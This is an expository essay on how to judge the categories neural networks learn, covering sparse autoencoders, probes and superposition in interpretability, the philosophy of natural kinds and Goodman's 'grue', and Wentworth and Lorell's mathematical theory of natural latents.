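# How to judge the categories that AI models learn

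## What is a learned category, and what exactly is being judged?

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit its training data. In the process, it comes to treat some inputs alike. Image models have parts that respond to edges, and text models have parts that keep track of open brackets and quotation marks. These groupings, which nobody specified in advance, are learned categories. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find them and work out what they are. Some of the groupings they report are surely better than others. Before choosing a standard for judging them, we need to specify what is being judged, because saying that a model has a category for something makes claims about several things at once.

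The first letter of a word is a convenient example of a learned category. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives each token as an index number that doesn't include the spelling, yet it can still spell. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their prompts listed a few words with their first letters, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", and ended with a word such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. Since the model can do this, something in it must distinguish words that start with S, such as "sun", "snake" and "short", from words like "dog". The questions are what that something is and how to tell whether it is a good category.

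### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model processes each token in a series of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, which is a vector of numbers (a couple of thousand in a model of this size). Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers read from it. If the model treats "sun" and "snake" alike in some respect, their activations should also be alike in some respect.

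On the usual hypothesis, the shared part is a direction. Write *a* for the activation and φ for a vector of length one in the same space. The dot product φ·*a* then measures how far the activation points along φ. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, state the hypothesis in its strong form as

$$a \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where α_i is the strength of the i-th direction for the input at hand. The activation for "short" would be some amount of an S direction, plus some amount of a direction for small size, plus others. In the weak form, only some categories work this way. The survey finds decent support for the weak form and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, so a direction is the standard candidate for what sits inside the model, and probably not the only kind of thing that does.

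A neuron is one entry of the vector, which makes it a special case of a direction, one that runs along a single axis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which each neuron is monosemantic, meaning it fires for only one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated categories. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2020 study of a small language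 model whose neurons fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. For example, suppose three features are stored as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and a later layer reads each feature by its dot product and treats negative values as zero. If one feature is present at strength 1, it reads as 1, and the other two come out at −1/2 and are treated as absent. If two are present, they partly cancel and each reads as only 1/2. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero and every feature reads as 0. Superposition therefore causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in the same input, and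 much more otherwise.

Whether superposition occurs in large models is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated it in very small networks and called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own.

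### Vehicle and content

So far "the S category" could mean a direction in a vector space or a property of words. Philosophers of mind have standard terms for this distinction, vehicle and content, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend it to interpretability researchers in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The vehicle is the internal signal whose function is to carry information, and the content is the external condition that the information is about. In the example, the vehicle is a direction in Gemma's residual stream and the content is the property of starting with S. The direction has a layer, a length and an angle to other directions, while the property has instances and borderline cases. Editing the direction does not change which English words start with S.

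Researchers use "feature" both for the content that a model represents and for the vehicle, the structure inside the model that represents it. Chanin and colleagues use it for the content, an idealised concept. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use it for a subspace of the model's representation space, and treat whether that subspace means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues also mean a geometric structure, but they require it to predict a concept and to have a causal role in the model's behaviour. "The model has a feature for S" can therefore be true on one usage and false on another. The tidiest policy is to keep "feature" for the vehicle and "category" for the grouping that it stands for. "Concept" can then mean a category as a person understands and names it, which allows for categories that no human language has a word for.

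Another question is what gives a vehicle one content rather than a similar one. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats instead of cat-shaped things. Similarly, if the S direction responds to "sun" and "snake", it could stand for the letter or for the sound. A test can distinguish the two only if it includes words like "cent", which starts with the sound but not the letter, or "sugar", which starts with the letter but not the sound.

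### How researchers find a category

The oldest method is to study single neurons by collecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly and looking for what they have in common. This method is limited because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers also often look only at the top inputs. Even if the top twenty are all words beginning with S, the inputs that activate the neuron more weakly may not be.

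A probe starts from the other end, with a concept that the researcher already has. Chanin and colleagues sorted tokens by first letter and fitted a logistic regression to the activations. For the letter S it computes

$$p(\text{S} \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

and the fitted weight vector *w* is a direction for "starts with S". They fitted the probes on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested them on the remaining 20. Probes are simple and often accurate, but they find only what somebody asked for. Their success is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, who rank evidence on a ladder from correlation through intervention to counterfactuals, an accurate probe sits on the bottom rung. It shows that the information is there to decode, and leaves open whether the model does anything with it.

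With clustering, the researcher doesn't have to choose a concept in advance. An algorithm groups activations that lie close together, and the researcher then inspects each group. Common versions put each activation in exactly one cluster. This is a problem for a word like "short", which starts with S, is an adjective and relates to size, because its activation can be grouped by only one of these properties.

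The sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids that forced choice, and most of the recent literature on learned categories is about it. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE latent is one entry in that dictionary. In the notation of Chanin and colleagues,

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

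The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation *a* into a list *f* with one number per SAE latent. The function σ sets negative values to zero, so most latents are inactive. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds the results to get the reconstruction â. Each SAE latent therefore has a rule for when it fires and a direction that it contributes when it does, and the two need not match.

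Training minimises a loss. In the version that the survey by Barez and colleagues treats as canonical, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, at a price λ that the researcher sets. What the researcher really wants to keep down is the number of latents that fire, but this count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the sum of their strengths stands in for it. The substitution has side effects. An SAE could shrink all its numbers and lengthen its directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty without silencing a single latent, and for this reason the directions usually have a fixed length of one. Top-k SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers for each input.

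No term in the SAE's training loss rewards a latent for matching a category, either in the world or in anyone's mind. Researchers hope that a dictionary that represents each activation with only a few directions will contain the model's own features.

Researchers describe an SAE by three numbers. Dictionary size is the number of SAE latents. The ones that Chanin and colleagues took from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, had about 16,000 or 65,000, while Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, went from 768 to 98,304 on a single layer of the older model GPT-2. L0 is the average number of SAE latents that fire on one input. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

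$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

where ā is the average activation. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average every time. At a given dictionary size, a lower L0 generally costs some explained variance. Both can look excellent while the individual latents make no sense, because neither says anything about what a latent fires on.

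Ablation is one of two operations that test whether a feature has any effect. The researcher removes the feature from the activation, for instance by setting an SAE latent's value to zero, and checks how the output changes. In the spelling task, the researcher tracks the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25.

Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If adding the S direction at "dog" made the model answer S, that would be evidence that the direction is involved in spelling.

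### Four things that can go wrong separately

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE, finds a latent that fires on words beginning with S, and labels it "starts with S". The result has four parts, any of which can be good while another is bad: the grouping, the model's representation of the grouping, the latent that the SAE returned, and the label.

The quality of a grouping depends at least partly on what it is used for. "Starts with S" is an excellent grouping for spelling but nearly useless for guessing what a word means. A grouping can also be bad because it mixes two things. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of SAE that learns from pairs of inputs that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together across the pairs, the method recovers only a blend of the two. A more careful label would describe the blend accurately, but the blend would be just as unhelpful to anyone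 who wanted to know about sentiment.

A model can represent a good category poorly. "City names" is a reasonable category, but if a neuron fires for city names, date formats and code, you can't tell from its activity alone whether the input contains a city or a date. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this need not be a training failure, since sharing may be an efficient use of limited space. It becomes a failure when features that share space appear in the same input and weaken each other, as in the plane with three directions. This is mostly not a problem for rare features, but the book advises that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

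The S example is the best available case of a faulty unit. In one Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short". A different latent, 1085, fires on variants of that word and carries some of the S direction. The model still spells "short" correctly, and the probe classifies it correctly from the same activations. So the grouping is sound and the information is present in the model, but the SAE's latent doesn't capture the whole group.

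A label can be wrong even when the unit it describes is a good one. In another SAE from the same collection, latent 7112 seems to fire on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Both look like reasonable units, and Chanin and colleagues say that such a split is not necessarily a problem. But a researcher who glanced at a few examples from latent 7112 and labelled it "starts with L" would have mislabelled it. A worse mistake is to find meaning in a group that has none. Joshi and colleagues cite topic modelling, a technique that sorts documents by their vocabulary, where labels imposed meaning on arbitrary clusters. One modest safeguard is to allow the answer that there is nothing to describe. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a language model was given 30 tokens from inside a set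 and 30 from outside it, and had to return either a rule of at most 20 words or "no clear pattern".

When a unit and its label disagree, it isn't always obvious which is wrong. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) makes the disagreement exact by defining a concept as a set of objects *M* paired with a set of sentences *T*. *M* must contain all the objects of which every sentence in *T* is true, and *T* must contain all the sentences that are true of every object in *M*. Latent 6510 with the label "starts with S" fails this test, because the sentence is true of "short" but the latent leaves "short" out. Changing either the unit or the label could fix the mismatch. For example, the label "starts with S, except for 'short' and any other words that the latent misses" would satisfy the definition, though hardly anyone would want that description.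 The definition can therefore detect a mismatch but can't determine whether the unit or the label is wrong. In this case, outside evidence shows that the latent is wrong, because the probe and the model's own spelling both get "short" right.

Researchers and philosophers have proposed six main standards for judging learned categories, and they apply to different parts of this picture. A category fits the world if it follows a division that exists independently of the model and the people who study it. It recurs if other models, or other analyses of the same model, produce the same grouping. It has sharp boundaries if there is a clear answer for every input and no unexplained exceptions like "short". It supports prediction to the extent that knowing something belongs to the category lets us infer other facts about that thing. The fifth standard, causal use, applies to the model's representation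 and requires that the model rely on it to produce its outputs. The sixth, description, applies to the label and requires that people can state in words what the category contains and be right about new cases.

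## Should a category match divisions that exist in the world?

Intuitively, a good category follows a real division in the world, as "gold" does. "Things that Fred owns" doesn't, though it may be useful to Fred. Philosophers call groupings like gold natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry describes them as groupings that don't depend on humans, and the chemical elements are the usual example. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, trace the idea to Plato's *Phaedrus*, which compares good classification to carving an animal at its joints. The comparison doesn't explain how to recognise a joint, and much of the later philosophy is about how to do so.

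### From joints to shared properties

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill proposed judging a category by how much its members have in common. Khalidi, in *Naturalizing Kinds*, retells Mill's example of the botanist Linnaeus, who sorted plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers. Plants with the same number usually had little else in common, so Mill called the system artificial. He thought the members of a real kind share an inexhaustible list of properties. Khalidi doubts that anyone can say what an inexhaustible list is. He would instead accept a set of shared properties that matter to science and don't follow logically from one another. Without the second condition, "things heavier than ten kilograms" would count as a real kind, because its members are also all heavier than nine kilograms, eight kilograms, and so on.

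Shared properties matter because they support induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, started from a puzzle of Carl Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically the same claim as "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so it should be evidence that ravens are black, which seems absurd. Quine argued that ravens form a kind and non-ravens don't, so a few non-ravens tell us little about the rest. People have an innate sense of which things are similar, and he thought natural selection had tuned it to regularities that matter for survival. But colour dominates human judgements of similarity and counts for little in physics. As Khalidi recounts, Quine expected chemistry to replace such judgements with matching molecules, and biology to replace them with common ancestry or shared genes.

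Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, describes a problem with counting shared properties. He uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties, and properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". For example, a salmon, a trout, a dolphin and a horse form 16 possible classes, including the empty one. Four of these classes contain both the salmon and the trout, and four contain both the salmon and the horse. If every class counts as a property, the salmon has as much in common with the horse as with the trout.

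So Mill's count works only if we restrict which properties are counted. Lewis restricts it to an elite minority of natural properties, the ones that make things resemble each other and are relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Being metallic might be fairly natural because it rests on a close-knit family of more basic properties, while being "golden or wooden" does not. This account describes what natural properties are supposed to do without identifying them, and Lewis allows that a philosopher might take "natural" as a basic term and leave it unanalyzed.

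Richard Boyd's account is more useful to an investigator. *From naturalness to materiality* (Ludwig, 2023) summarizes Boyd's kinds as clusters of correlated properties that some mechanism keeps together. Robins, for example, tend to share a body shape, a song and a diet because they inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. No property has to be present in every member. "Vertebrate" began as a word for animals with a spinal column, but Khalidi points out that biologists now define the group by descent and include some animals that have no vertebrae. By contrast, "round and green things", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, covers Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. No mechanism keeps their properties together, so learning something about the apples is no guide to the tennis balls.

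### Grue

You might hope to skip the metaphysics and let the data decide, by keeping whichever categories fit the observations. In 1955 Nelson Goodman showed why this can't work. He chose a future time *t* and defined a new word, "grue". A thing that someone examines before *t* is grue if it is green. Any other thing is grue if it is blue. (No emerald has to change colour to be grue.)

Suppose that people examine 100 emeralds before *t* and find them all green. Every one of them is also grue. So there are two hypotheses, that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue, and each gives the observations *D* a probability of 1. By Bayes' rule,

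$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid D)}{P(\text{grue}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{green})}{P(D\mid \text{grue})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})} = \frac{1}{1}\cdot\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{grue})}$$

The evidence doesn't change the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities, and even a million emeralds examined before *t* wouldn't change it. Yet one hypothesis predicts that the first emerald examined after *t* will be green, and the other predicts that it will be blue. If we have a good reason to expect green, we must have had it before we examined any emeralds.

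Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter definition depends on the vocabulary you start with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is contrived because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" cover blue things examined before *t* and green things otherwise. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention *t* to define "green", as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise".

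Peter Gärdenfors instead proposed a geometric test, which requires a natural category to be a convex region, meaning that anything lying between two members is also a member. In a space with axes for colour and time, green is convex and grue isn't, because the grue region jumps from green to blue at *t*. But this result depends on the axes. If one axis runs from grue to bleen, grue fills an unbroken strip and the green region jumps instead. Scholz and Vosgerau quote Gärdenfors's own worry that people could choose their own space and so make their favourite properties count as natural.

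I think Boyd's account does better than either brevity or geometry. Traces of metal make emeralds green, and this mechanism doesn't depend on when anyone looks. No mechanism that we know of would make the unexamined ones blue. Still, the belief that chemistry will work the same way after *t* is an induction from past observations, and Goodman could build a grue-like rival to it. Knowledge of causes rules out many possible categories, but gaining that knowledge required some prior view about which properties to take seriously.

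### Conventions, purposes and overlapping kinds

Conventionalists hold that natural kinds don't exist independently of the people who talk about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* entry describes sceptics who think that calling one property more natural than another projects human concerns onto the world. This view easily explains why "green" seems better to us than "grue", but it has more trouble explaining why some categories are more useful than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people who deny that there are natural kinds usually accept this difference in usefulness, so they need another way to explain it. For example, a community could adopt "things that make a noise when stepped on" as its central scientific category and still learn very little from it.

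A category can also depend on convention without being arbitrary. Marriage exists only because societies have rules about it. But in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, and none of these differences is part of the definition of marriage. The category "married" therefore passes Mill's test, provided we don't rule out conventional categories in advance.

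John Dupré thinks the world has real divisions, but more than one set of them. Mill's own examples support him. To study anatomy, a zoologist sorts fossils into families that correspond to living species, while a geologist sorts the same fossils by period to date the rock. Both groupings are useful, and it would be odd to insist that one of them must be a mistake. If Dupré is right, a model isn't wrong just because its categories cut across the familiar ones.

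Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon use purposes to choose among the many real divisions. They hold that a kind must serve the aims of the people who classify, and must do so because of how the world is. Mill similarly said that a property's importance depends on what the classification is for, but he then tried to describe a purely general classification, made for a spectator who knew every property of things and had no special interest in any. Khalidi thinks this was a mistake. The example of the four animals suggests he is right, because a spectator with no interests would have no reason to give having gills more weight than belonging to some random class.

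Ludwig would drop the term "natural kind" altogether. He considers a category whose properties cluster stably but which is useful for only one narrow inquiry. It passes Matthew Slater's test, which requires only stable clusters, but fails Laura Franklin-Hall's, which requires a grouping to be useful for many different inquiries at once (the counterpart for AI would be several separately trained models learning the same category). Once we know both results, asking whether the category is really natural adds little. Dropping the term seems right for learned categories. A researcher can instead report which properties cluster, how stably, and for what use.

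### Are dolphins fish?

These positions appear in a long-running argument about whether dolphins can be called fish, much of it on the forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, set out the background in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). He described a space with a dimension for every property, such as mass or volume, in which each object is a single point. Robins and sparrows form a dense cluster, with penguins and ostriches further out. In his view, a word points to such a cluster. "Feathered flying things" is an acceptable definition of birds, even though penguins don't fly, because it leads the listener to the right region. People form categories by observing clusters that already exist. In another essay from the same year, Yudkowsky insisted that dolphins don't belong on a list of fish.

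*Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (Zack Davis, 2019) argues that a category is wrong to the extent that relying on it makes predictions worse. An opponent can object that a list can't be wrong. Ancient sailors wanted a word for finned creatures that swim in the sea, and dolphins fit that description. Davis grants that the sailors had a good reason. If you have never seen a dolphin and learn that it lives in water, you can correctly guess that it has fins and a streamlined body. But grouping dolphins with fish leads to worse guesses about other traits, such as how they reproduce. About 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, so someone who relies on "fish" might give live birth a probability of 3 per cent. Davis scores a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Dolphins give birth to live young, so that guess scores log₂ 0.03, or about −5.1 bits,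 while a confident correct guess would have scored close to 0.

The opponent could reply that we can call dolphins fish, remember that they are unusual fish, and predict everything just as well. Davis answers with a toy example. One cluster of objects, the Foos, is centred at (1, 2, 3), and another is centred at (2, 4, 6). Somebody widens "Foo" to cover both, sees an object whose first number is 2, and claims that they will still predict 4 and 6 for the others. But the averages for those numbers in the new category are 3 and 4.5, so anyone who predicts 4 and 6 must still be using the old distinction, whatever they now call it.

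This is a good point about labels, and it also applies to AI, since renaming an SAE latent doesn't change what the model computes. It proves less about categories, because Davis assumes that once you know an object's category, its first number doesn't help you predict the others. Without that assumption, the information needed for the prediction still has to be somewhere, but a single wide category with a rule can supply it. The second centre is exactly twice the first, so the rule "the second number is double the first, and the third is triple" predicts 4 and 6 perfectly. In terms of activations, the two clusters could be one direction at strengths 1 and 2.

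A more serious criticism is that somebody must choose the properties, and decide how much each one counts, before there are any clusters to find. Davis admits that nobody knows how to list all the properties of a thing. In Davis's example, a dolphin is the point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2), where the first two numbers describe its life in water and the last two describe its mammalian traits. The typical water-dweller is at (1, 2, 2, 1) and the typical mammal is at (8, 9, 9, 10). The dolphin almost matches the water-dweller on the first pair of numbers and the mammal on the second, so Davis concludes that it belongs to both clusters. To put it in only one, we have to decide how much weight each pair gets. With equal weights, the dolphin is closer to the mammal, at a squared distance of about 95, compared with 135 to the water-dweller. If the first pair gets more than about 59 per cent of the weight,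 the dolphin is closer to the water-dweller.

Davis responds that values may determine which dimensions you look at, but the world determines what clusters you find there. You can reasonably leave mountains off a political map, but not leave Everest off a map of mountains because your sister died climbing it. I don't see a good answer to this from someone who thinks any boundary is as good as any other. Some categories will be worse for answering your questions, even if you wish they weren't.

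Davis also discusses people who pick their dimensions in bad faith. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. A job's title then determines its pay, and carries 0.918 bits of information about it. If half of the low-paid jobs are then given grand titles, the figure drops to about 0.25 bits. The title "Vice President" still predicts what the business card says, but Davis objects that a boundary drawn on so few dimensions leaves out the ones that matter.

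That is surely right about the job titles, though "the ones that matter" depend on a person's purposes. Job-seekers care about pay, while sailors might care about where an animal swims and not about how it gives birth. Davis argues that the sailors' category came to look wrong as people learned more about animals. This requires the extra dimensions to count for everyone, including people who never ask about them, and the argument doesn't establish that. It does show that "fish" is a bad category for predicting reproduction. A more ambitious programme, on natural latents, tries to derive the right variables from statistical patterns in the world. If it succeeded, the critics would have much less to object to.

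### Matching the world and matching people

A neural network's training data correspond to the emeralds examined before *t*. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If wolves always stand on snow in the training photographs, "wolf" and "animal on snow" fit those photographs equally well, and only a photograph that breaks the pattern, such as one of a wolf on grass, can distinguish the two categories.

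A realist who wants to check a model's category would need to test it on a different sort of data rather than rely on its record in training. They would also need to check whether its members share properties that weren't used to pick them out, and ideally find a common cause. The category "starts with S" is useful for little besides spelling, and it does about as poorly on these tests as Linnaeus's grouping of plants by their stamens. The realist standard suits categories that are supposed to support inferences about many things, but it is a strange demand to make of a category with one narrow use.

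Freiesleben distinguishes matching the world from matching our concepts, which are easy to confuse. A natural kind exists independently of human goals. A human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. That requirement is weak enough that the four humours of ancient medicine meet it, although they correspond to no real division in the body. Freiesleben allows that human concepts in general may be social conventions.

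This difference is hard to apply to a language model, because its data consist of text. A model that learned from old medical books would need some category for "hysteria" to predict their text. That category would match a real pattern in what doctors wrote and a concept they had, but not any disease. We therefore need to say which part of the world we mean before asking whether a category fits it.

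There is also evidence of the reverse case, where a network learns a real pattern that people don't use. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such mistakes can happen because classifiers often rely on patterns that people don't notice or need, but that do predict the right answer in ordinary images, such as a texture typical of sweaters. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts of this sort than human ones.

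Transfer learning, which means reusing parts of a trained network for a new task, offers some support. It often works well with little new data, so the network can't have learned only the quirks of its first dataset. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't quite show that the network has learned natural kinds, because the photographs in the new task may well share many of those quirks. Most of the studies that Freiesleben reviews also concern image classifiers trained on labels that people supplied, so when such a network learns human concepts, the labels may be the reason.

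Freiesleben's test for whether part of a network represents a concept has two conditions. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions. A snow detector in the wolf classifier could meet both conditions, since it would activate on snow and removing it would spoil the predictions. The category of wolf that depended on it would still be a bad one, because a model can use a concept that is a poor guide to the world.

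Research methods can also make the difference hard to see. Testing with concept activation vectors, which Freiesleben discusses, fits a probe for a concept and then steers along the probe's direction to see whether the model's prediction changes. In one study, it showed that a classifier relied on red to recognise fire engines. But if basketballs are the only orange things among the examples, a direction fitted to "basketball" might represent the colour orange. Researchers must also choose which concept to probe for, so the method will never find a concept that no human has.

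## Can fit to the world be stated mathematically?

The dispute about dolphins got stuck on which properties count, a choice that comes before any clustering. That choice may be less free than it looks. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI researcher John Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". For instance, a mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. A dog watching the same cat from across the yard would have reason to keep track of the same few quantities and ignore the rest.

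### The natural abstraction hypothesis

This idea has developed into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which combines several claims. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates them, which helps because someone can easily accept one and reject another.

Abstractability is the claim that large systems have small summaries that predict well. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer will do by tracking voltages instead of individual electrons, and can usually ignore the exact voltages too and treat the chip as a logical circuit. Almost everyone accepts some version of this claim.

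Universality is the claim that most minds and learning systems arrive at similar summaries, drawn from the same fairly small pool. Different systems might track a rotating gear's speed, mass or temperature, but none is supposed to track the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. The pool is also supposed to be roughly discrete. Hardly any system should track the gear's speed plus some multiple of its temperature, for example, even though varying the multiple would give an endless family of slightly different categories. The claim is vague about which systems "most" covers. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that Wentworth's working guess is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Universality resembles realism about natural kinds, except that it readily includes human-made things such as cars.

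The redundant information hypothesis describes natural abstractions mathematically, as functions of information that the world repeats in many places or conserves over time. The hypothesis could be false even if universality is true, because networks might share most of their categories (which researchers can measure) for a reason unrelated to redundancy, such as having trained on the same text. But it is the claim closest to something people can prove theorems about.

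### Natural latents

Two models can make identical predictions but work completely differently inside. Quine made this problem famous, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from it. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a statistical model of the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts, but they may explain the observations with different latent (unobserved) variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

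The answer uses two conditions. A latent variable mediates between two parts, X₁ and X₂, if, once you know its value, you can learn nothing more about either part from the other. If you roll a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls, because they have nothing else in common. A latent variable is redundant if you can work out its value from either part alone. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it if every patch shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated.

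Entropy turns these conditions into numbers. The entropy of a variable Λ, in bits, is

$$H(\Lambda) = -\sum_{\lambda} P(\lambda)\,\log_2 P(\lambda)$$

It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after you see X₁, and it is zero exactly when X₁ determines Λ. Two parts are conditionally independent given Λ if, for every value of Λ, the probability of a pair of outcomes is the product of their separate probabilities. When this fails, the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) measures by how much, as the number of bits that X₂ still reveals about X₁ to someone who already knows Λ. A natural latent with error ε then satisfies

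$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\epsilon$$

where the first inequality is mediation and the other two are redundancy.

An example with coins shows why both conditions are needed. Let S, A and B be independent fair coins. One camera records S and A, so X₁ = (S, A), and another records S and B, so X₂ = (S, B). The coin S meets both conditions exactly, since either camera reveals it and someone who knows it learns nothing about A from B. The pair (S, A) also mediates, since it contains everything that the first camera records. But the second camera doesn't record A, so redundancy fails by 1 bit, and A doesn't belong in a shared category. A constant, meaning a variable with only one possible value, meets the redundancy condition because either camera is enough to work out its value. But it fails to mediate, because it doesn't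 explain the 1 bit that the cameras share.

Real observations are messier. Suppose each camera misreads S one time in ten, and the two make their errors independently. S still mediates. But a camera that reports heads now leaves a 10 per cent chance of tails, so

$$H(S\mid X_1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

and almost half of the bit is missing.

| Latent variable | Mediation error, clean | Worst redundancy error, clean | Mediation error, noisy | Worst redundancy error, noisy |
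|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| S and A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.47 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

In the noisy world, no variable meets both conditions exactly. Every combination of readings now has some chance of occurring, so only a constant is certain to come out the same from every camera's readings, and a constant leaves 0.32 bits of shared information unexplained. Under the exact definition, a single unreliable camera therefore means that there is no natural latent. A definition that fails this easily would be useless for temperature, let alone for dogs, so the theory needs to tolerate errors.

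Grouping observations into larger chunks also helps. If each camera takes nine readings of S with independent errors, the uncertainty about S drops from 0.47 bits to about 0.005. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the rolls of a die of unknown bias. Their error bound grows with the number of parts, so treating 1,000 rolls as 1,000 separate parts gives poor results, while two batches of 500 should do much better.

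### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

By the main theorem, if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant across them, then Λ determines R. Intuitively, any information the two parts share must pass through Λ, and they share all the information in R.

The exact version has a short proof. Because R is redundant, you can calculate it from either part, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Fix a value of Λ, pick any value *r*, and let *p* be the probability that R equals *r* given that value of Λ. The two parts are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too, and the probability that both equal *r* is *p* × *p*. But both are equal to R, so this probability is also *p*. Hence *p* = *p*², so *p* is 0 or 1. This holds for every *r*, so R has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

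With errors, the result becomes

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\;\le\; I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda) + H(R\mid X_1) + H(R\mid X_2)$$

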